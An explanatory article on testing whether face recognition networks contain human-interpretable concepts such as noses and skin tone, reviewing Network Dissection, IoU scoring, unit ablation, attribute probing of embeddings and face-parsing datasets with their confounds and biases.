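# Whether face recognition networks encode facial parts and skin tone as human-interpretable concepts, and how to test this

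## What a face recognition network computes, and what it would mean for it to contain a concept

A face recognition network is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Engineers train it so that photographs of the same person give similar embeddings and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. Each training photograph is labelled only with the person's identity, not with facial parts such as the nose and mouth or with skin colour.

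Some of the numbers inside a trained network may rise and fall with properties that people can name, such as a nose, eyeglasses or dark skin. Researchers call these properties concepts. One reason to look for them is privacy. Users provide their faces to be recognised, and *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) describes extracting anything else from the stored embedding without consent as a violation of privacy. Another reason is fairness. Recognition accuracy differs between demographic groups, as *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) recounts, and an auditor would want to know whether some part of the network tracks a sensitive attribute such as skin tone. Decisions are usually explained with a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most, but heatmaps are a poor substitute for concepts. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025)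 points out that they often look alike for correct and incorrect decisions, and a bright patch over the nose doesn't show what about the nose mattered.

### From photograph to embedding

Before the network runs, other software aligns and crops the photograph. *MobileFaceNets* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a pipeline in which a detector finds the face and five landmarks on it. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks sit near standard positions, and crops it to 112 × 112 pixels. These steps keep the proportions of the face, so a long nose stays long. They also put almost every nose near the middle of the crop, which makes it harder to show that a unit responds to noses rather than to whatever is in that position.

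The crop enters the network as a grid of 112 × 112 positions with three colour values at each. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the nearby values by its own weights and adds up the results. The sum is high where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. The grid of numbers from one filter is an activation map, and the filter's output as a whole is a channel. A "unit" here means one channel, or one number in a layer that has no grid. A few studies examine a single position within a channel, which is called a "neuron". The next layer slides its filters over all the maps of the layer before it, so its units can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

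Going up the network, the maps get coarser and more numerous. Ozturk and colleagues list the sizes for a standard face network built on the ResNet design, a common family of deep convolutional networks:

| Stage | Positions | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Input crop | 112 × 112 | 3 colour values |
| Block 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| Block 2 | 28 × 28 | 128 |
| Block 3 | 14 × 14 | 256 |
| Block 4 | 7 × 7 | 512 |
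| Embedding | none | 512 |

Each position in the last grid corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels, though its value depends on a wider area around that square. A nose covers only a few of the 49 positions. An experimenter can still lay a map of these values over the photograph and check whether the high ones fall on the nose, but the outline will be rough.

After block 4 that stops being possible. The network strings the last grid out into one long list (7 × 7 × 512 gives 25,088 numbers) and computes each number of the embedding as a weighted sum over the whole list:

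$$e_k = \sum_{i,j,m} W_{k,i,j,m}\, F_{i,j,m} + b_k$$

Here $F_{i,j,m}$ is the value of unit $m$ at position $(i,j)$, and $W$ and $b$ are weights learned in training. The sum runs over every position, so $e_k$ can depend on both the chin and the forehead and doesn't correspond to any one location on the face. Sizes vary between designs. The network in *Susceptibility to Image Resolution in Face Recognition and Trainings Strategies* (2021) ends in a 4 × 4 grid with 2,048 units, which it also flattens and reduces to 512 numbers. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* that visualizing a unit's preferred input is of limited value at this level.

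### Comparing two faces

To compare two photographs, software takes their embeddings $a$ and $b$ and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system reports a match if the result exceeds a chosen threshold.

Real embeddings of different people are well separated on this measure. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of about 13,000 photographs. For a 50-layer ResNet trained with the ArcFace method, the average distance was 0.29 between photographs of the same person and 0.996 between photographs of different people, equivalent to similarities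 of 0.71 and 0.004.

The choice of threshold trades false matches against missed matches. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that the default setting in a public test of recognition algorithms run by NIST, the US standards agency, allows one false match per million comparisons of different people. At that setting, a new entrant from the company Iris ID missed about 1.1% of true matches in one category of border photographs. If a pair's score is far from the threshold, it can change considerably without changing the match decision, which matters when testing whether the network uses a concept.

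### What training on identity favours

ArcFace shows where the pressure in training comes from. In the method, which Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced, the network carries an extra layer during training that holds one direction, a "centre", for every person in the training set. For a photograph of person $y$, let $\theta_y$ be the angle between the embedding and that person's centre, and $\theta_j$ the angle to the centre of each other person. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

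$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

with $s = 64$ and $m = 0.5$ radians, about 29 degrees. The margin $m$ makes the right answer artificially harder, so the embedding has to move well towards its own centre before the loss gets small. After training, engineers throw the extra layer away and keep the embedding. In one of the paper's smaller runs, LFW photographs ended up on average 28 degrees from the centre of their own person's embeddings, while the nearest other person's centre lay about 67 degrees from it.

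A network can lower the loss by making its embedding vary with nose shape, even though the formula has no term for noses, because the shape of a nose is much the same in every photograph of an adult and differs from one adult to the next. The middle of the face contains a lot of information about identity. When Ozturk and colleagues trained a network on only the central 56 × 56 pixels of the crop, a quarter of its area, it verified identities about as well as a network given the whole face, though that square includes more than the nose. Smiles and lighting direction vary between photographs of the same person, so an embedding that changed with them would push that person's photographs apart.

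Leroy and colleagues tested this reasoning on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "male". For each label, they measured how much the distances between faces that share it differ from the distances between faces that do not, and how much the label varies among photographs of a single person. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.57 to −0.66 across five networks, so attributes that vary less within a person tend to shape the embedding more.

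Training seems to keep unhelpful concepts from interfering with recognition without erasing them. Parde and colleagues could estimate head angle to within about seven degrees from the embedding of a network trained on identity, even though such training ought to remove that information. Leroy and colleagues used generated faces and also found that embeddings were fairly sensitive to head angle and age, though least sensitive to contrast and illumination.

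Skin tone is a harder case. A person's skin pigment is fairly stable, which should make it useful, but the colour a camera records also depends on the light. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023), in *What's color got to do with it?*, found that one person's skin varies widely in colour across photographs collected from the web. They also trained networks on colour photographs and on greyscale copies. A shallow 18-layer network did worse without colour, but a 101-layer network showed no significant difference on the standard benchmarks. When they gave a network trained on colour the same pairs of photographs in colour and in grey, the two sets of similarity scores correlated at about 0.97.

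This is good evidence that deep networks gain little from hue, but much weaker evidence about skin tone, because a greyscale picture still shows whether skin is light or dark. Skin tone also has several confounds, which are properties that vary together with the labelled concept, and one of them is image brightness. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) reports that, on two datasets with skin tone labels, the score for an image's average brightness falls as skin gets darker. A unit that responds to dim pictures could therefore be mistaken for one that responds to dark skin. Face shape is another confound, to the extent that it varies with ancestry.

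### Three claims about a nose unit

Suppose someone reports that a certain unit in block 4 is a "nose unit". The report could mean at least three things.

Saying that a unit encodes the concept "nose" could mean that the unit responds to noses. To support this claim, an experimenter needs a probing dataset, a set of labelled images separate from the training images, in which people have marked the noses. The unit's activation map should be high on the marked regions and low elsewhere. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) turned this comparison into a standard score. But alignment puts every nose in the middle of the image, so a unit that responds to whatever is in the middle would also score well. To distinguish the two, the experimenter should include faces where a hand covers the nose or the head is turned. Even if the unit does respond to noses, every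 face has one, so a unit that responds equally to all of them can't help identify the person. Only differences in its response from one nose to another could help.

A second interpretation is that nose shape can be predicted from the network's embeddings. To test this, the experimenter leaves the network unchanged and trains a separate model to predict a label such as "big nose" from the embeddings. Terhörst and colleagues did this for 113 attributes with two networks, FaceNet and ArcFace. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which weights faces with and without the attribute equally, so guessing scores 50%. On CelebA, the scores for FaceNet and ArcFace respectively were 77% and 76% for "big nose", 72% and 69% for "pointy nose", and 97% and 91% for eyeglasses. As the researchers remark, it is odd that removable things like glasses are easier to predict than the nose, since the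 networks are built to identify people. Part of the reason may be that people agree more about glasses than about what counts as a big nose. On LFW, where the team had first discarded about half the labels as unclear, "pointy nose" moved from their hardest class of attributes to their easiest.

Success of this kind shows that the embedding contains information about the label, but not that any single unit carries it. The classifier may combine all 512 numbers, and a concept can be encoded in such a combination, called a direction. The information may not even be about noses. The same classifier distinguished men from women on CelebA with at least 98% accuracy, so if annotators call men's noses big more often, it could predict the nose label better than chance from sex alone. Failure is even weaker evidence, because, as Terhörst and colleagues note, an attribute their classifier could not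 predict may still be present in a pattern too complicated for the classifier or the amount of data. This matters for skin tone, because accuracy from FaceNet embeddings was only 76% for "pale skin" on CelebA, but 95% for "Black" and 97% for "White" on LFW. We can't tell from these figures whether the embedding carries ancestry mostly through the shape of the face or the "pale skin" labels are poor.

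The strongest reading is that the network uses the unit to recognise people. To test this, the experimenter has to set the unit to zero, or otherwise change its value, and see whether the matches change. Under the definition in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction. The philosopher Harding has a similar "use criterion" for language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the notion less general. That is a fair worry for language models but a small one for a network with a single task.

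The result of removing a unit takes some care to interpret. The arithmetic is simplest for a number in the embedding. With embeddings scaled to length 1, the similarity of two faces is a sum of 512 products, one per number. For a typical pair from the same person, with a similarity of 0.71, each product contributes about 0.0014 on average. Removing one number will rarely move a pair across the threshold, even if the network makes full use of it. The experimenter should therefore look at pairs close to the threshold, and check that removing other units at random has less effect. The effect should also be specific to noses. Two people who differ mainly in the nose should become harder to tell apart, while two people with similar noses should remain about as distinguishable as before. If everyone becomes harder to recognise, the experiment shows only that the unit is important.

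Most published evidence about units concerns the first claim, and Freiesleben doubts that it supports the third. In the object recognition work that Freiesleben reviews, removing units that researchers had matched to concepts reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Whether the same holds for face recognition networks is an empirical question.

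### Local concepts, global concepts and the other kind of network

A nose is a local concept because it occupies a region that an annotator can outline, while skin tone and apparent age are global properties of the whole face. This difference determines which tests make sense. A unit whose activation map covers all the visible skin could be responding to dark skin, pale skin or skin of any kind, and the overlap would be equally good in each case. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to compare how strongly the unit responds to different faces, which may also differ in ways that confound the comparison. The embedding has no spatial positions, so even a nose concept can be tested there only by comparing faces.

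Many experiments on "face networks" examine face attribute classifiers rather than face recognition networks. An attribute classifier is trained on labels for a property such as age, gender or smiling. It may have the same layers as a face recognition network and may even start from the same weights. But because it is trained to predict the property, a unit for smiling in a smile classifier is roughly what one would expect. The same unit in a network trained only on identity would be surprising, since a smile varies between photographs of one person. The study by Terhörst and colleagues uses both kinds of network. FaceNet and ArcFace are trained on identity, and an attribute classifier reads their embeddings. The classifier's accuracies are evidence about what FaceNet and ArcFace contain. A concept found among the classifier's own units would be weak evidence about either recognition network,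 because training on attribute labels could have produced it.

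## Network Dissection: matching units to labelled image regions

The usual way to test whether a unit responds to a concept comes from research on networks that recognise objects and scenes. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treated each unit as a program for outlining something in a picture, and looked for the concept it outlined best. The networks tested classified objects or places, or learned from tasks such as colouring grey photographs. None was a face recognition network, though later studies have adapted the procedure to look for facial concepts.

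### The procedure

Network Dissection first requires a probing dataset in which people have outlined many kinds of thing. Bau and colleagues built one called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled", by merging five existing collections. It has 1,197 concepts and, according to *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), over 60,000 images.

| Type of concept | Labels | Average images per label | What a label covers |
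|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | An outlined region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | An outlined region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | An outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Single pixels, named by software |

The label counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words occur under two types. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

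Next, the experimenter runs every image through the network and records each unit's activation map. For each unit $k$, software finds the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of its activations pass, counting every position in every image:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

The threshold applies to the whole dataset, so a unit can have a large active region in one picture and none in the next. The map is much coarser than the picture. Software therefore enlarges it to the picture's size, filling in values between neighbouring positions, and marks the pixels that reach $T_k$. Call the marked region in image $x$ $M_k(x)$, and the region that annotators labelled with concept $c$ $L_c(x)$. The score for the pair is the intersection over union, or IoU:

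$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both regions, and the denominator counts the pixels in either. Both sums run over all images in the dataset that have labels of the same type as $c$, because a missing "leg" label doesn't show that a leg is absent if nobody labelled the parts in that image. Bau and colleagues label each unit with its highest-scoring concept, provided the score exceeds 0.04, and call the unit a detector for that concept. They rate a layer by how many different concepts have a detector in it.

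Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, and the unit's active regions cover 0.5% of those ten million pixels, or 50,000. Lamps cover 80,000 pixels, and 20,000 of the active pixels fall on lamps. The union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 110,000, or about 0.18. If candles cover 30,000 pixels and the unit is active on 4,000 of those, the IoU for candles is 4,000 / 76,000, or about 0.05, which also passes the cut-off. The procedure still labels the unit a lamp detector, because it keeps only the label with the highest IoU.

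### What a score above 0.04 means

Real scores are often lower than in this example. The units that Bau, Zhou and colleagues display on their *Network Dissection* project page have IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293. Freiesleben objects that even the best published examples overlap by only about 30%, and that the 0.04 cut-off is very low and unexplained. The cut-off is indeed low, since an active region and a labelled region of equal area reach an IoU of 0.04 when they share only about 8% of that area.

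The cut-off is also far above what chance would produce. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit whose active regions fell at random would score about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. Bau and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks. This is a good reason to trust the cut-off for comparing networks, which was their aim, but it doesn't help to establish whether a particular unit is a nose unit.

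A unit with a low IoU can still be useful for detecting an object, even if it traces the object's outline poorly. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an airplane unit with an IoU of 0.09 in a network trained only to classify scenes. They applied a simple threshold to the unit's peak activation to identify airplanes in ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs. This was 85.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

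The 0.5% activation threshold matters at least as much as the 0.04 cut-off, though it gets less attention. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 for a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of them, even if every active pixel lies inside the concept. Skin covers much more than that in a close crop of a face, so an experimenter who kept both settings would tend to miss a unit that responds to skin. But loosening the threshold can give different units the same label. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer account of the method, one unit matches paintings and another matches horses at the strict setting, but the best label for both at looser settings is "brown".

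Bau and colleagues also had human raters check the labels for AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, which had been trained to recognise places. Raters looked at 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of phrases written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages probably overstate how well the method works, because they cover only units that people had already managed to describe (194 of the 256 in the last layer).

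This kind of check can also accept labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a unit is active only on the dogs and the cat, a rater who sees just those three pictures will accept "animal" as readily as "pet". IoU distinguishes the two labels because it also counts the animal pictures on which the unit is inactive. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

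Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures in two ways. They took a correct concept and either deleted half of its labels at random or added as many random false ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. IoU did so for about 94% of units in the first test and nearly all in the second, and was one of only five measures to pass. They then took units whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how well each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. IoU got 0.81 and plain correlation 0.88, where 1 is perfect. IoU is therefore a defensible score, but the researchers think its thresholding loses information by reducing activations to on and off, and that no single threshold suits every unit.

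The winning label also depends on which images the experimenter happened to collect. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a bound on the resulting error. If $n$ is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured IoU for one concept is within

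$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. To cover all the concepts on a list at once, $\delta$ has to be divided by the length of the list. For Broden's 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, an error below 0.04 requires about 3,400 images per concept, while the average part label has 854. The bound is a worst case and treats each image as a single yes or no, so actual errors should be smaller. It does give a reason to distrust a label that barely passes the cut-off, or one that barely beats the runner-up.

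Yan and colleagues suggest checking labels by resampling. The experimenter draws a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, labels the units again, and does this 100 times. A label that wins in nearly every round doesn't depend on a few pictures. On a 50-layer ResNet trained on objects, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that replaces outlined regions with a model trained on images and text. The researchers suspect this is because Network Dissection uses the location of each concept in the picture. Resampling can't remove a confound such as position, because the noses in aligned faces will be in the middle of the picture in every round.

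### Are single units special?

With so many concepts to choose from, perhaps almost any pattern of activity would match something. Earlier research had in fact found random mixtures of units to be as interpretable as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. At each position these units give a list of 256 numbers, $f(x)$. The team multiplied the list by a random rotation matrix $Q$:

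$$r = Q f(x)$$

Each number in $r$ is a weighted mixture of all 256 units. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, and multiplying by the transpose $Q^T$ recovers the original list exactly. The team then dissected the mixtures as if they were units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations gave smaller drops.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports repeating the rotation test ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects. Interpretability dropped clearly in both. The paper also describes retraining the upper layers of a network on rotated and on unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without, so good performance doesn't require interpretable units.

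This is strong evidence against the idea that any direction would have matched something, because the mixtures were tested with the same concept list and cut-off as the units. But a random mixture of 256 units is a weak comparison, and single units tend to do worse than combinations chosen to match a concept. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi learned weights for combining a layer's units, then compared the combination with the best single unit on held-out images. On average, the combinations were better both at outlining concepts and at telling whether an image contained them. For some colours they were up to four times better. Parts were outlined best by combining about eight units.

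De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the units of language models with both random rotations and the best rotation they could find. They matched the units of one model to those of others and measured how well the matched pairs correlated on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Across the study's comparisons, the original units fell well short of the best rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports evidence of the advantage over rotation in image networks, finding that networks trained from different random starting points line up better unit by unit than after a rotation.

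Individual units may look special because of the activation function, a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, that the network applies to each unit separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) argues that choices like this in how the network computes are the only reason. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues trained 180 small image classifiers either to resemble a reference network's units or to differ from them, and those that resembled them were more accurate. However, their measure of resemblance also reflected the overall arrangement of the activations, so the units may not fully explain the difference in accuracy.

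If the activation function is the reason, single units should also be somewhat special in the convolutional layers of a face recognition network. The same argument gives little reason to expect this of single numbers in the embedding, because each is a plain weighted sum and rotating all the embeddings together would leave every cosine similarity unchanged.

### Concepts without a unit and units with several concepts

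ResNet had the most detectors of any design that Bau and colleagues tested. But Freiesleben points out that only about a quarter of the listed concepts matched any of its units, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane". This counts against the idea that a network stores each human concept in its own unit.

Network dissection gives weaker evidence about whether the network has learned the concepts that no unit matches. Some may be missing because they are of no use for its task. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network that had learned to colour grey photographs, whose input contained no colour. Other concepts may be spread over several units, which the method can't detect because it scores units one at a time. A unit can also go unmatched because it responds to something that isn't on the list of labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*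 gives two examples, the corner of a room and the leg of a wooden stool, which is so much narrower than "chair" that the IoU would be low. A face network in which no unit matches "nose" could still carry detailed information about noses.

Newer methods don't use a fixed list. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to work out a unit's label over several rounds. It reports that the method may pursue only one concept when a unit responds to several, and that it has trouble with specialised subjects that the two models handle poorly. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports that labels describe units more faithfully when the labelling system also gets contrasting examples. Two of its three measures, including the one with the clearest gains, rely on generated pictures of the proposed label. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests of this sort favour labels that are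 too narrow. For example, if a unit responds to all pets, the label "dog" will score well because generated dogs activate the unit strongly, and the test doesn't check whether cats do too.

Narrow labels are a problem for Network Dissection as well, because it reports one concept per unit. One of the units it examined, in a network called GoogLeNet, responded to both horses and dogs. Fong and Vedaldi found that units often help to encode several different concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, show that finding a unit for a concept and finding a concept for a unit are separate problems whose answers need not agree. They work with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as a few active features, but the point holds for ordinary units. In one of their illustrations, a unit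 is active on every tiger and also on every car. Someone looking for tiger units would find it, and someone describing it would have to say "tigers and cars". In the same way, the best nose unit in a face network may match mouths even better. (Hierarchical Network Dissection, a later version of the method for faces, deals with overlapping concepts and with global ones such as skin tone.)

### Switching units off

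IoU can't show whether the rest of the network uses a unit. On their project page, Bau and colleagues call the interpretable units they found "just a hint". The 2020 study went further by removing units.

Bau and colleagues used a version of VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They relabelled its units with two changes to the method. The activation threshold kept the top 1% of activations, and a segmentation network, which outlines objects automatically, replaced the human annotators. To remove a unit, they set its output to zero without retraining or changing the rest of the network. For each kind of scene, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when each was removed. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects below on new images.

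The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. The table shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing scores 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

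Removing the 20 units only lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 scenes from 53.3% to 52.6%. Other scenes showed the same pattern. When each scene's own 20 most important units were removed, average accuracy on that scene fell to 53.0%, close to guessing. Units that were important for many scenes also tended to have higher IoUs, so a unit's label is at least loosely related to how the network uses it.

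Citing an earlier experiment in which removing units did little damage, Freiesleben infers that ResNet would still recognise airplanes fairly well without its 37 airplane units. In VGG-16, by contrast, removing 20 well-chosen units reduced accuracy on a class almost to chance. But Bau and colleagues chose those units by how much damage removing each one did, and looked at their labels only afterwards. Their experiment shows that a few units carry most of the information about a scene, and that the top labels for ski resorts make sense. It doesn't show that removing all the snow units would stop the network from using snow.

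The same study did choose units by label in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" cut the area of trees in the pictures by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. In some pictures, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The equivalent test for a face recognition network would be to remove the units that best match "nose" and check whether the damage is specific to noses.

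## The 2018 MIT thesis and the labelling of noses, eyes and mouths

Looking for nose units with Network Dissection requires pictures with the noses outlined. Broden is poorly suited to this because most of its labels are for scenes and everyday objects. Dethy's (2018) MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the usefulness of NetworkDissection*, instead used a hand-labelled dataset of facial features, skin tones and textures.

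Dethy ran the method on networks that classify faces by age and gender. Every network had units that matched facial features and units that matched skin tones. Dethy regards skin tone as relevant to policy and suggests that the method could help find sensitive attributes inside a network. The labels cover only age and gender, so a unit for skin tone is more surprising than a unit for wrinkles would be. Skin tone may have been useful for classification, since stubble and wrinkles look different on dark and light skin. Or it may have varied with age or gender in the training photographs.

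Dethy also checked whether the labels depended on the probing dataset, and found that they were robust to adding new concepts and samples. This is reassuring, because each added concept could have changed a unit's label. But the check doesn't rule out confounds that the new samples share with the old ones.

These were all face attribute classifiers, not face recognition networks. A network that judges age and gender can discard the differences between two 30-year-old women, which a recognition network has to keep. The thesis is therefore good evidence that Network Dissection can find facial units in a network trained on faces, but weak evidence that training on identity produces them. The thesis also seems to have gone largely unnoticed. Three years later, *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection* (Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas, 2021) described the use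 of Network Dissection on face models as unexplored.

### How researchers outline facial parts

Face parsing divides a picture of a face into labelled regions, most directly by hand. *MaskGAN* (2019) introduced CelebAMask-HQ, which contains 30,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 19 classes of region, including the nose, lips, each eye and each eyebrow. Annotators drew the regions at 512 × 512 pixels, half the width of the originals, because labelling at full size would have cost too much. Reviewers checked every outline, and annotators refined the outlines over several rounds.

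Outlining facial parts carefully takes a lot of labour. In *EasyPortrait*, Kvanchiani, Petrova and colleagues (2023) describe a dataset of 40,000 photographs for video-calling software. They split the labelling into four tasks, such as eyes and brows or lips and teeth. Five crowd workers and one better-qualified annotator did each task, making 24 drawings per photograph. The final outline combines the crowd's average, weighted 0.3, with the qualified annotator's expert-checked version, weighted 0.7. Images have an average of 655 outline points, compared with 194 in Helen and 106 in LaPa, two older datasets.

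Annotators also have to agree on what belongs to each part. Kvanchiani and colleagues found that almost all the earlier datasets count beards as skin and nostrils as part of the nose, and that some count glasses as skin. An experimenter using such labels could mistake a unit that responds to beards for a skin unit.

A less laborious way to label facial parts is to start from landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes. Software finds the points and turns them into regions, so once it exists, labelling another thousand faces takes almost no extra work. Teotia and colleagues fitted an ellipse around the landmarks for each part. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022) used landmarks to mark out the hair, forehead, cheeks, eyes, nose, mouth and jaw in *Activation Template Matching Loss for Explainable Face Recognition*.

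But an ellipse is only roughly the shape of a nose, and the software doesn't fail at random. *Face Mask Removal with Region-attentive Face Inpainting* (2024) reports that the software couldn't find all 21 landmarks in 5,600 of CelebA's 202,599 photographs (2.8%) because of the way the heads were turned. An experimenter most needs those photographs to distinguish a response to noses from a response to the middle of the picture. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (2019) tested seven methods and found that they do worse on older adults with dementia than on healthy older adults.

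Some faces are lost even earlier, because software has to detect a face before it can place landmarks on it. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022) measured gaps of 8.4, 5.9 and 7.0 percentage points in detection accuracy between skin tones for three common detectors. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) still found notably lower detection performance on the faces of Black people. An automatically labelled dataset could therefore have too few dark-skinned faces, and those it has may be the better-lit ones.

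The third way is to train a network on existing outlines and use it to label new photographs. *FaceX* (2024), a method for explaining face attribute classifiers, uses the CelebAMask-HQ outlines where they exist and a trained face-parsing model everywhere else. A trained model usually follows the shape of a part better than an ellipse does, but it can learn the mistakes and conventions of the people who labelled its training set.

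The main datasets differ in whom they picture as well as in how people labelled them:

| Dataset | Images | Source of the outlines | Faces | Drawback for testing nose units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebAMask-HQ | 30,000 | Drawn by hand, then refined | Celebrities, mostly facing the camera | Noses nearly always central |
| Helen | 2,330 | Generated from landmarks that crowd workers placed | Portraits from the web | Small, with known labelling errors |
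| LaPa | 22,176 | Automatic, guided by 106 landmarks, then refined | Faces from two older collections, with more varied poses | Aligned faces |
| Face Synthetics | 100,000 | Automatic | Computer-generated | No real people |
| EasyPortrait | 40,000 | Drawn by hand and checked | 13,705 people from several continents, many with turned heads | No nose label on release |

Helen's creators searched for "portrait" in several languages to reduce cultural bias. Other collections were less careful, and *FairFace* (2019) gives indirect evidence that an older one, Labeled Faces in the Wild, had a narrow range of faces. A race classifier trained on LFWA+, a version of that collection with attribute labels, was right for 96.5% of white faces in a set of Twitter photographs but only 28.4% of the others. A parser trained on similar faces might not fail as badly, because a nose is easier to outline than race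 is to classify, but researchers should still check its outlines separately for each group.

For Network Dissection, small errors in an outline matter less than leaving out some kinds of face. If a nose is a square of 22 × 22 pixels in a crop of 112 × 112, and its label is one pixel too wide on every side, the label and the true nose still have an IoU of 0.84. The map from the last block of a standard face network is much coarser, with cells 16 pixels wide. It therefore seems sensible to let a parser label most photographs and have annotators concentrate on the turned heads, covered faces and groups that the parser's training set lacked.

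### When the nose is always in the middle

Aligning the faces creates a problem that perfect outlines wouldn't solve, because a unit that is always active in the middle of the picture would still match "nose".

A convolutional unit can respond to a position in the image even though its filter does the same arithmetic everywhere. Networks usually pad the edges of each map with zeros, and a unit deep in the network takes input from an area wide enough to include those edges. That area can also include the eyes above the nose and the mouth below it. A supposed nose unit might therefore be responding to the middle of the picture, to the gap between the eyes and the mouth, or to the nose itself.

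Shifting the crop helps test the first of these possibilities. The experimenter cuts the face out of the original photograph again, off-centre, and moves the nose label with it. A nose unit's active region moves with the nose, while the active region of a unit that responds to the middle of the picture stays in place. If the nose is 22 pixels wide, moving the crop sideways by 16 pixels leaves 27% of the old nose region inside the new one, so a unit fixed to the centre would still overlap the label. Moving it by 22 pixels removes the overlap, but that is a fifth of the picture's width, and a network trained on aligned faces may behave strangely on such a crop. It makes sense to try several distances and check that the active region moves in proportion.

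Lin and colleagues went further and removed alignment from training as well. They trained VGG face recognition networks on 17 million photographs of 360,000 people, cropped by a face detector but not rotated into a standard position. Some of the networks had an extra training term that rewards each unit for having at most two peaks in its activation map, without using part labels. They then measured how consistently each unit matched the same facial part across photographs. The extra term raised this score in 14 of 15 comparisons. The units the researchers display include ones for the mouth, the nose and each eye.

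These results are more relevant here than Dethy's because the networks were trained on identity. But one of the displayed units is active to the right of the nose and another to the right of the right eye. The training term rewards a peak anywhere, so it may produce units for places on the face as readily as units for parts. The researchers describe the active areas in networks trained without the term as random. A detector's crop also still puts most noses near the middle of the image. All the networks were fairly weak, with 91% to 94% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild without alignment. FaceNet, one of the recognition networks that Teotia and colleagues examined, scores 99.6%.

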